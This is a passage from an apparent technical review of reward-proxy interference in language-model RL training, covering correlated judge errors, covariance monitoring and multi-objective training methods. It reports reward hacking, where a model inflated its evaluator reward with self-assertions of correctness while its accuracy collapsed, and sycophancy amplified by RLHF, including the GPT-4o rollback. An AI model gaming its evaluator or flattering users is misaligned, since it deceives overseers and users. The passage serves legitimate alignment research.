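A third audit avoided this difficulty by using math problems with known answers. It tested all 31 possible panels of the five judges on 120 problems, each with 32 attempted solutions. The five judges together chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct solution on 10.0% of the problems, while a perfect selector would have succeeded on 36.7%. The worst-case rule, a disagreement penalty and weights based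 on the error covariances each reached 10.8%, one problem more than the average. The model that wrote the solutions was right only 3% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence about judges of stronger models.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for these problems. With 80 pairs of solutions, the guarantee was no tighter than the limit that the range of the scores already implied. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

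### Errors across model families

Models from different companies can still make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. In the same study, language-model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even among equally accurate models.

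Studies from 2026 have measured the effective number directly, mostly with language models that vote instead of reward models that give scores. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for e-commerce data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had open-weight and frontier models choose the better of two responses.

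| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

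In Kohli's panel, errors correlated only slightly more within a model family (about 0.44) than across families (0.39). The gap was larger in *SynthAVE*, at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these items are ambiguous, and the correct answer is defined only as the majority view of 100 people. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of judges was only 2.7.

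The effective number of votes doesn't measure how accurate those votes are. On one benchmark, the three frontier judges counted as 1.4 votes, and their majority was right 93% of the time. Five open-weight judges counted as 2.8 votes, but their majority was right only 71% of the time. Adding the five open-weight judges to a group of six frontier judges doubled the effective number and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93% that the three frontier judges reached alone.

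An average correlation can also miss errors that only some of the judges share. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on up to 20% of comparisons, choosing those where judges biased by response order already favored the other response. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0, but only 79% of the decisions backed by at least three-quarters of the judges were still right. Although the reversal was artificial, it shows that a panel's majority can become less accurate even as its judges appear more independent.

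### What an ensemble is worth

Ensembles work best when their members err in different directions. In the formula, two judges whose errors correlate at −0.5 are equivalent to four independent ones. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) describes such a case in training models to fill in missing parts of images. One reward model favored bright, detailed, vividly colored images, and another favored dim, simple, muted ones. Averaging reward models gave more balanced images, and in the follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), the ensemble had the best results across benchmarks.

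The evidence on whether a panel beats its best member is mixed. In *SynthAVE* the panel beat every individual judge. In Kohli's tests the best judge matched or beat the panel, by as much as 6.5 points, although identifying that judge required knowing the correct answers. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes helped little, and the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost compared with independent judges. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best still gains some protection from a panel, and most of it comes from the first few members. Five of Kohli's judges had an effective number of 1.96 on average, compared with 2.18 for all nine.

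That protection may not last through long training. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics without an answer key. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy first rose above 90% and later collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions came to include many phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer." Averaging four evaluators from different families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found wrong solutions that most evaluators judged correct.

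When Rentschler and Roberts went back to the single evaluator and showed it the correct answers to 1% of the training prompts, accuracy declined only slightly over the same long run. This small amount of outside information helped more than adding three evaluators had. They tested this only on mathematics problems with definite answers, so the result may not carry over to qualities such as clarity or helpfulness, which have no answer key.

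## How to detect interference

The easiest way to look for interference requires no training. A team takes the model it intends to train, samples several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, scores every response on every proxy, and computes the covariances. It then uses the covariance rule to forecast how each proxy will move at first. Later movements are harder to forecast, so the team also needs trial runs, monitoring during training, and tests of qualities it doesn't reward.

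### Covariance within prompts

The team should compute the covariances separately for each prompt and then average them. Pooling all the responses can give the opposite answer, as in this example with two prompts:

| Prompt | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, first response | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Easy, second response | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Hard, first response | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hard, second response | 0.1 | 0.3 |

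Over all four responses, the proxies correlate at +0.8. Within each prompt they correlate at −1, because the response that does better on A does worse on B. The pooled figure is positive only because both proxies score higher on the easy prompt. The law of total covariance separates the two parts:

pooled covariance = covariance of the prompt means + average covariance within prompts

0.08 = 0.09 − 0.01.

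Training compares responses to the same prompt, so it depends on the within-prompt covariance of A and B (−0.01), not the pooled covariance (0.08). If A has a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, B's within-prompt covariance with the weighted total is twice that covariance plus B's within-prompt variance, or 2 × (−0.01) + 0.01 = −0.01, so B falls. The pooled figures would give 2 × 0.08 + 0.10 = +0.26, which would wrongly suggest that B will rise.

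Real scores show a milder version of this gap. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares a GPT-5 judge's scores with reference scores on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The correlation was 0.47 over all responses but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. In a second test, the correlation over all responses was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges, from GPT-5.2 (0.87 against 0.70) to Llama-3.3-70B (0.31 against 0.23). Landesberg studied how well a judge picks the best of several fixed responses and did not train any models, but the same arithmetic applies to two proxies.

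The choice of responses also affects the measured correlation. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt's set, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. A team should therefore sample responses from the model it is about to train, with the same settings that training will use, rather than from a ready-made set of good and bad examples.

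Coarse scores can hide a relationship. The GPT-5 judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it tied two-thirds of the pairs of similar responses. A tied pair contributes nothing to a covariance. If training will use the same coarse scores, zero is the correct contribution, since tied responses earn the same reward. But to learn how the reward relates to an underlying quality, the team needs a finer measure of that quality. Asking the judge to compare two responses directly cut ties from 60% to 4% on one set of pairs and brought its choices much closer to the reference. But direct comparison takes more calls to the judge, and it did worse than separate scores when Landesberg compared the two methods at equal cost on sets of four responses.

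### Forecasting a quality that no proxy covers

The same calculation works for a quality outside the bundle, as long as someone can score it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, applied it to agreement with users' mistakes. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance with the reward is

p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it),

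where p is the share of the model's responses that have the trait. The sign depends only on the gap between the two means.

To estimate the gap in reward between agreeing with a user and correcting them, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling on ordinary responses. Choosing from more samples made the selected answer more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

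This is good evidence that a measurement made in advance can predict the direction of a change, but weaker evidence that it can predict the size, because the researchers fixed the share of agreeing responses at one half. A model that agrees with mistakes 5% of the time has a p(1 − p) of about 0.05 instead of 0.25, so its sycophancy would initially change about a fifth as fast for the same gap.

Strong optimization can also reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user and half correct the user's mistake. Every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing responses, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5, for an average of 0.05, so the covariance predicts less agreement. As predicted, the highest-scoring of 8 samples agrees with the user only 4% of the time. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 agrees 99% of the time, because the samples nearly always include one of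 the rare high scorers. An audit with 64 agreeing responses would miss those high scorers more often than not. It is therefore useful to examine the highest-scoring responses in a much larger sample as well as the averages.

### Trial runs with one proxy, and with one left out

Short training runs show effects that the starting covariances can't, such as a habit carrying over from one prompt to another. The team trains on each proxy alone, on the whole bundle, and on the bundle with one proxy missing, and measures every proxy after every run. Hypothetical results for the mathematics model might look like this, with each cell giving the change from the starting model:

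| Rewards used | Correctness | Shortness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Shortness only | −0.25 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Clarity only | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| All three | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| All but correctness | −0.08 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| All but shortness | +0.32 | −0.15 | +0.36 |
| All but clarity | +0.10 | +0.28 | +0.05 |

Mirrored cells in the top three rows differ, which shows that the effects are asymmetric. Rewarding shortness lowers correctness by 0.25, while rewarding correctness lowers shortness by 0.10. Rewarding correctness raises clarity by 0.20, while rewarding clarity raises correctness by 0.05. These comparisons depend on the unit and on how far each run has gone, so the team should choose both before it sees the results.

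The lower rows show how each proxy changes when the model trains on more than one. All three proxies rise when the model trains on all of them, so a comparison with the starting model reveals no interference. But correctness rises by only 0.12, compared with 0.30 when it is the only reward. Leaving out shortness restores the gain, while leaving out clarity makes almost no difference, so shortness is responsible. Lu and Jiang ran the settings in the first four rows but not the last three.

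For a small enough step on a plain weighted sum, training on proxy j alone and leaving j out of the bundle would give the same estimate of j's effect on proxy i. Training on j alone changes proxy i by ηwⱼCov(rᵢ, rⱼ), and leaving j out removes exactly that term. The two estimates diverge as training continues. A run on shortness alone can end in two-token responses that the full bundle would never produce, so it may exaggerate the harm. Leaving out one of two near-duplicates may change little because the other keeps pushing in the same direction, which would make both look unimportant. Dropping both together avoids this. With GRPO, removing a proxy also changes the standard deviation used for normalization, so the remaining proxies gain influence even if their weights stay the same.

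Repeated seeds are needed to tell a real difference between runs from noise. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, final accuracy with three equally weighted rewards had a standard deviation of 0.05 across Lu and Jiang's three seeds. If two settings both vary that much, the difference between their three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be noise. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the standard deviation was 0.21 and the standard error of the difference would be 0.17, so even a gap of 0.30 is doubtful. Asymmetry is harder to establish than interference because it is a difference between two effects, each with its own error.

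With n proxies, the full table needs 2n + 1 settings. At three seeds per setting, three proxies take 21 runs and six take 39. If each trial lasts a tenth as long as the real run, 39 trials use about as much compute as four real runs. A team with many proxies can reduce the number of runs by doing the leave-one-out trials only for proxies whose covariances look suspicious.

Shortening the trials is a riskier way to save resources. In Lu and Jiang's 315-step runs, accuracy under the three joint rewards peaked at around step 30, so a trial a tenth as long would have stopped near the peak. Between steps 20 and 40, accuracy averaged 0.47 in the joint runs and 0.51 in the accuracy-only runs, a difference a team could easily have accepted. By the end, the figures were 0.36 and 0.54. Using a smaller or older model for the trials is similarly risky because interference varies so much between models.

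### Plotting each proxy during training

The total score is a poor way to detect interference. On the summarization dataset XSum, the average of Lu and Jiang's three rewards rose from 0.47 to 0.60 over the run, while coverage of the reference summary collapsed. Plotting each proxy separately would have shown the collapse almost immediately, because coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps. Lu and Jiang evaluated their models on held-out problems every five steps, which is often enough to catch such a drop.

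Proxies whose standards change, such as Lu and Jiang's conciseness reward, need a second plot that tracks a fixed measure. For conciseness, that measure is length in tokens, which was one of the clearest warnings of a decline in their experiments.

The drop from the peak is easy to compute but biased, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. Suppose accuracy is flat and each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 60 evaluations will be about 0.07 above the true level, and the curve will seem to have declined by that much. Lu and Jiang's definition of interference includes a noise threshold that reduces the risk of mistaking noise for interference, but some of the drop in their accuracy-only runs may still be noise. Smoothing the curve before finding the peak reduces the bias. Choosing the peak step on one set of problems and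 measuring the drop on another removes it.

### The record of covariance monitoring

A team can also track each proxy's covariance with the update, which adds negligible computation because the scores are already available. COVER, Lu and Jiang's method for adjusting weights, averages these covariances over a batch and smooths them with a moving average, because a single batch is noisy.

Lu and Jiang also report the negative share, the fraction of training prompts on which a proxy covaries negatively with the total score. On IFEval, the instruction-following dataset, helpfulness declined and its negative share was about 0.42, which they take as a case where the measure detected a problem. Their results on other datasets make the measure look less reliable. The figures below are for equal weights and cover the whole run.

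| Dataset and objective | Negative share | Mean covariance | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 0.439 | 0.0000 | None |
| IFEval, helpfulness | 0.416 | +0.0003 | −0.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 0.286 | −0.0001 | +0.33 |
| XSum, coverage | 0.019 | +0.0004 | −0.19 |
| MBPP, pass rate | 0.000 | +0.0081 | −0.14 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.000 | +0.0144 | +0.77 |

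The two objectives that declined most had negative shares near zero. Of the three objectives with high negative shares, two did not decline, and one of those improved greatly. The third, helpfulness, declined as expected, but only by 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across three runs.

The false alarms occur because the negative share counts prompts without regard to the size of the covariance. Harmlessness scored 0.999 from start to finish, so its differences between responses were tiny and their signs were meaningless. The negative share can also miss real interference. If 98 prompts have a covariance of +0.001 and two have −0.1, the negative share is 2%, but the average is negative and the proxy falls.

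The misses are harder to explain. The rule covers only a single step, and an average over the whole run can hide a change of sign. Coverage on XSum fell in two bursts, one in the first ten steps and another near step 100. In a run of 300 steps, a ten-step burst in which half of the prompts had negative covariances would add only 0.017 to the overall share of negative covariances, and the reported share is just 0.019. A plot over time would show such a burst, but Lu and Jiang report only averages for coverage, so we don't know whether one occurred.

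Even then, there may have been no visible sign of interference. A habit of writing less can spread from prompts where it is rewarded to prompts where it reduces coverage, while the covariance on the latter prompts stays positive.

A low covariance is no more reliable a sign of interference than a negative one, because it may only mean that a proxy has leveled off, as accuracy did on GSM8K. COVER reacts whenever a smoothed covariance is below a target. It reacted at every step for coverage on XSum, but also at every step for harmlessness, where nothing was wrong.

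Covariances are more useful for finding the cause of a decline already visible in the plots. With a weighted sum, the team can compare the terms that each reward contributes. In the four-response example, where shortness stalls, the terms show that correctness holds it back twice as strongly as clarity does.

### Counting conflicting responses and gradients

Some training methods look for conflict in individual responses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, normalize each reward separately and call a response conflicting if it is above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. They also compute how much of the signal survives when the advantages are added:

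surviving share = |sum of weighted advantages| / sum of their absolute values.

The four responses to the mathematics problem give the following values:

| Response | Correctness | Shortness | Clarity | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, right | +1.00 | −1.73 | +0.58 | 0.05 |
| B: brief, right | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.58 | 1.00 |
| C: bare guess, wrong | −1.00 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.65 |
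| D: brief, wrong | −1.00 | +0.58 | +0.58 | 0.07 |

The proxies conflict on three of the four responses, and their advantages nearly cancel for A and D. Training on the summed advantage would still raise all three proxies, because each has a positive covariance with it. A high value of the measure indicates wasted signal, which slows learning, but doesn't mean that any proxy is getting worse.

The labels are also unstable, because they depend on which other responses are in the group. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept a set of tool-calling responses fixed and changed the group around them. Enlarging the group from 4 responses to 64 changed 16% of the labels when there were two rewards and 27% when there were three. Even in a group of 64, replacing the other responses changed 5% to 6% of the labels.

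Comparing responses in pairs avoids this dependence. A pair conflicts if each response beats the other on some reward, whatever else is in the group. In the example, only two of the six pairs conflict, A with C and A with D, so the source of the conflict is A, the long right answer. In a conflict-free comparison, one response is at least as good as the other on every reward and better on at least one. Xu and colleagues found that 87% to 88% of the responses labeled as conflicting had such a comparison with at least one other response in their group.

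Researchers in multi-task learning usually look for conflict in gradients instead. They compute the cosine between two objectives' gradients (the inner product divided by the product of their lengths) and treat a negative value as a conflict. Lu and Jiang tracked these cosines on three models. The values were mostly zero or above and drifted toward zero, with no sign of the coming falls in accuracy. The method also needs a separate backward pass for every objective, so it takes more compute than calculating covariances and, on this evidence, is no better at detecting interference.

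### Measuring qualities outside the bundle

Every measurement of the proxies misses what the proxies miss. Afrin and Shihab prove this for judges: the errors they share cannot be found from their own scores. A team therefore needs to test qualities that no reward covers, and a well-known failure at OpenAI shows what can happen without such tests.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

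The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers.

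The covariance rule shows how this could happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward contributes −0.10 to the covariance between flattery and the total reward, and each of three changes contributes +0.04. With any one change, the sum is −0.06, so flattery still declines and testing that change alone reveals no problem. With all three, the sum is +0.02 and flattery increases. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no ablation, a set of runs that remove one change at a time. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether the feedback reward was the main cause, a minor one, or harmless without the other changes.

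OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release. Offline tests of its behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' reactions. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward used the same kind of ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will therefore do well in the trial too.

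Leave-one-out runs would not have helped unless sycophancy was one of the measured outcomes. OpenAI said afterward that it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, would let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and would give more weight to hands-on testing.

Developers should run these tests during training as well as before release. Soubki and colleagues, whose Price-equation estimates tracked the spread of sycophancy under a reward for correctness alone, recommend monitoring unrewarded properties throughout training. It is hard to know which properties to monitor, but candidates from past failures include agreement with users' mistakes, length, overuse of lists, copied passages, missing numbers and answers in the wrong language. Reading a sample of the highest-scoring responses can reveal problems nobody anticipated. Developers should repeat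 a surprising result on fresh prompts before changing the rewards, because 40 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false positive will produce two on average.

A test also loses its independence if the team uses it to make choices. Picking the least sycophantic of 20 saved versions of a model is best-of-n selection on the sycophancy test, and the winner's score will be flattering because selection favors scores that were improved by chance. The team can get a fairer estimate by keeping a second set of prompts and using it only after choosing a version.

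## How to reduce interference during training

A team that finds interference can simply remove a proxy it doesn't need, or keep a version of the model saved before the decline. Neither is enough if every proxy matters and the decline starts early, so researchers have proposed changes to training itself. Their methods act on the weights, the gradients, the credit each token receives, the policies, or the data and rewards. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the people who designed them, and almost all of it comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

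### Changing the weights

Dynamic weighting adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. After each batch, an algorithm measures a property of each proxy, which it uses to set the weights for the next update. SAW uses each reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. MT-GRPO gives more weight to tasks on which the model is currently weaker. The method Lu and Jiang call Dynamic uses each objective's gradient.

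These methods have shown little benefit in later comparisons. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. SAW's average score over 15 benchmarks was within 0.6 points of that of GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately. MT-GRPO's average ranged from 1.2 points below GDPO's to 2.8 points above it. In Lu and Jiang's runs on MATH-500, Dynamic's final accuracy was 0.361, compared with 0.359 for fixed equal weights.

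COVER, which Lu and Jiang propose, raises a proxy's weight when the proxy covaries too weakly with the update. At every training step, it does the following for each proxy:

1. It computes the covariance, within each prompt, between the proxy's scores and the responses' advantages after clipping.
2. It averages these covariances over the batch and blends the result into a running average.
3. It finds the shortfall, which is the target minus the running average, or zero if the average has reached the target.
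4. It multiplies the proxy's weight by e^(rate × shortfall), where the rate sets how fast weights can grow.

A weight can therefore rise but never fall. When every proxy meets its target, training continues on an ordinary weighted sum. The extra computation is negligible.

Lu and Jiang tried six targets for accuracy on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. The table shows four of them, each averaged over three runs.

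| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.352 | 0.158 | 0.968 | 108 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The highest target worked best, but it made responses longer. Its lead of 0.077 in final accuracy is about two and a half times the standard error. That is reasonable evidence for a real effect, though picking the best of six targets somewhat overstates the lead.

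The running average was usually between 0.05 and 0.16. It never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so with those targets COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step, acting more like a schedule than a controller. A higher fixed weight might have done as well. Lu and Jiang checked this only on IFEval, where they fixed each weight at its average under COVER. Training with fixed weights led to a smaller share of constraints met than COVER (0.676 compared with 0.714) but higher helpfulness (0.764 compared with 0.729).

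Saving an early version of the model is a strong alternative to COVER. With fixed weights, accuracy on MATH-500 averaged about 0.47 between steps 20 and 40, higher than COVER's final 0.435. The early model's responses would probably be longer and less tidy, but Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER also gives up conciseness to protect accuracy.

COVER works best on gradual declines. In programming, it reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720. It did not stop the collapse in summarization. Coverage first fell sharply within ten steps, when its share of the weight had grown only from 33% to 35%. The share reached 68% by the end, but coverage still finished at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under fixed weights. The summaries had shrunk to about four tokens, so the model probably wrote fuller ones too rarely for the higher weight to reinforce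 them.

The right target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10, which did not help the smaller model, raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45. With a target of 0.40, accuracy was only 0.16 at step 210, compared with 0.31 under fixed weights, although results varied widely between runs. All these gains came from an algorithm without clipping. When Lu and Jiang used GRPO, COVER only matched fixed weights, even on the models whose accuracy fell.

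### Changing the gradients

Gradient methods compute a separate gradient for each proxy and change how the gradients combine. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative. Suppose a model has two parameters, and proxy A's gradient is (4, 0) while proxy B's is (−1, 1), so their inner product is −4. The table shows the update under four rules for combining the gradients and the resulting change in each proxy, in units of the step size.

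| Rule | Update | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | +12 | −2 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | +8 | +1 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| CAGrad with c = 0.5 | (1.88, 2.12) | +7.5 | +0.24 |

PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients) removes from each gradient the part that works against the other. A's gradient becomes (2, 2) and B's becomes (0, 1), so neither affects the other objective. PCGrad then adds the two. If the original gradients don't conflict, it adds them unchanged.

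MGDA (the multiple gradient descent algorithm) picks the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In this example, it puts a weight of 3/13 on A and 10/13 on B, which raises both by the same amount. If the shortest average has a length of zero, no small step can improve every proxy, and MGDA stops. The example also shows MGDA's main drawback, since A gains only 0.62 when another update could have raised it by 8 and still helped B.

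CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) starts from the plain sum of the proxies' gradients and searches nearby for the update that gives the least-helped proxy the largest gain. It searches within a distance of c times the sum's length, where c is a setting.

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt CAGrad to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They warn that CAGrad can overcorrect toward an objective that the developer gave little weight, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at its chosen weight. In tests on summarization and safety with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, they report better trade-offs than existing methods achieve.

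The cap doesn't always work as described. Suppose the correction consists entirely of B's gradient and B has a weight of 0.1. The cap reduces B's share from 1 to 0.1, but the algorithm then rescales the correction to its previous length, so the update is unchanged. Chen and colleagues also prove that their method converges to points where no small step improves every objective. Ordinary training on the weighted sum would stop at these points too, so the proof doesn't guarantee a better outcome.

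All these methods need a separate backward pass for each proxy, where a weighted sum needs only one.

### How nine existing methods compared

Lu and Jiang tested MGDA and three other gradient methods. GradNorm balances the sizes of the gradients, Nash-MTL treats the choice of update as a bargaining problem, and FAMO is designed to keep the objectives improving at similar rates. They also tested five methods that combine rewards: the fixed weighted sum, Dynamic, Lagrange multipliers, Tchebycheff scalarization, which focuses on the objective furthest from its ideal value, and PAMA, which applies the idea behind MGDA to rewards instead of gradients. They didn't test PCGrad or CAGrad.

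On the two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on MATH-500 fell at least 0.10 from its peak under every method except PAMA, which barely changed the models. MGDA caused the largest drop, 0.42 on the base model, compared with 0.14 for the fixed weighted sum. Tchebycheff and Lagrange multipliers left the base model with the highest accuracy, about 0.44, but its responses were three to four times as long as under COVER. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, however, the gradient methods avoided interference, as did every reward-based method except the fixed weighted sum and PAMA. PAMA again failed to learn.

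The IFEval results show how differently the methods can balance the same rewards. Before training, the model scored about 0.76 for helpfulness and 0.50 for constraints met.

| Method | Combines | Helpfulness | Constraints met | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Rewards | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Dynamic | Rewards | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Lagrange multipliers | Rewards | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
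| Tchebycheff | Rewards | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| PAMA | Rewards | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | Gradients | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | Gradients | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | Gradients | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| FAMO | Gradients | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| COVER | Rewards | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Training with Tchebycheff ended in one-token responses, and training with PAMA ended in responses of the maximum length. MGDA and FAMO maximized helpfulness, which here depends only on word count, but hardly improved the share of constraints met.

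Gradient methods may have had little to correct, because the objectives' gradients rarely pointed in opposing directions even though the objectives interfered. PCGrad changes an update only when gradients oppose each other, so it would usually have just summed them. MGDA changes the update even when they don't, because it gives more weight to the proxy with the shorter gradient. A proxy close to its maximum tends to have a short gradient, so MGDA may keep giving more weight to one with little left to gain. That could explain its results on IFEval, though nobody has checked.

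### Giving each reward to the tokens it concerns

In most algorithms, every token of a response receives the same advantage, even when a reward depends on only a few tokens. Suppose a model writes a database query in the right format but selects the wrong column. If the format reward gives the response an advantage of +1 and the reward for a correct result gives it −1, the two cancel on every token, and the model learns nothing from the response.

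Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, propose a method called MRTPO to separate the two signals. For each reward, they write down the information that its checker uses, such as the required format, an error message or the reference query. They then run the model over its own finished response twice, once with all of this information in the prompt and once without the part that belongs to one reward. A token is relevant to that reward if leaving out the information changes the model's prediction at that position. Half of the reward's advantage stays evenly spread, and the other half follows relevance:

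token's weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (token's relevance / average relevance in the response).

The weights average 1, so each reward's total influence on the response stays the same. With four tokens and invented relevance scores, the example becomes:

| Token | Relevance to format | Relevance to result | Weight for format (+1) | Weight for result (−1) | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format tag | 0.6 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | +1.50 |
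| Query keyword | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Table name | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong column | 0 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −1.50 |

Training now reinforces the tag and discourages the wrong column. MRTPO also limits the shift when several rewards concentrate on the same tokens.

Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GDPO on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On database queries, with three rewards, average accuracy was 68.6% with MRTPO and 67.3% with GDPO on one model, and 73.2% and 71.6% on another. On instruction following, with 5 to 13 rewards per prompt, MRTPO improved IFBench accuracy over GDPO by 2.4 points on one model and 3.2 on the other, but one of them scored 1.8 points lower on another benchmark. On tool calling, with two rewards, the two methods reached close final accuracy, but the model learned the format much faster with MRTPO. After ten steps, it used the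 right format 97% of the time, compared with 2% with GDPO.

Two further tests on database queries support the explanation. Shuffling the weights among a response's tokens removed the whole gain. Using one shared set of weights for all rewards kept about 1.0 point of the 1.6-point gain, so less than half of it came from treating the rewards separately.

A training step with MRTPO takes 10% to 20% longer than with GDPO. More seriously, the method needs a reward whose requirements can be written as text and that depends on particular tokens. Length doesn't qualify, so MRTPO would still spread a brevity reward evenly across tokens. Brevity was involved in most of the losses that Lu and Jiang measured.

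### Training separate policies

PRISM, the method that Liang and colleagues propose as an alternative to mixing rewards, trains one policy for each reward. It also trains a negative policy on responses that do badly on any of the rewards. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix selects which policy the network follows. To choose each token, PRISM combines the policies' logits, the raw scores from which a language model computes probabilities:

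combined logit = α₁ × (logit from policy 1) + … + αₙ × (logit from policy n) − γ × (logit from the negative policy).

The α weights add up to 1 + γ. In a test with three rewards, Liang and colleagues gave one policy an α of 0.55, the other two 0.25 each, and the negative policy a γ of 0.05. Moving the 0.55 to a different policy raised the score on that policy's reward without retraining.

In the ideal case, mixing policies leads to the same place as mixing rewards. The ideal policy for reward k multiplies each starting probability by e^(ηrₖ). Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so without the negative policy, combining two ideal policies multiplies the starting probabilities by

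e^(η(α₁r₁ + α₂r₂)),

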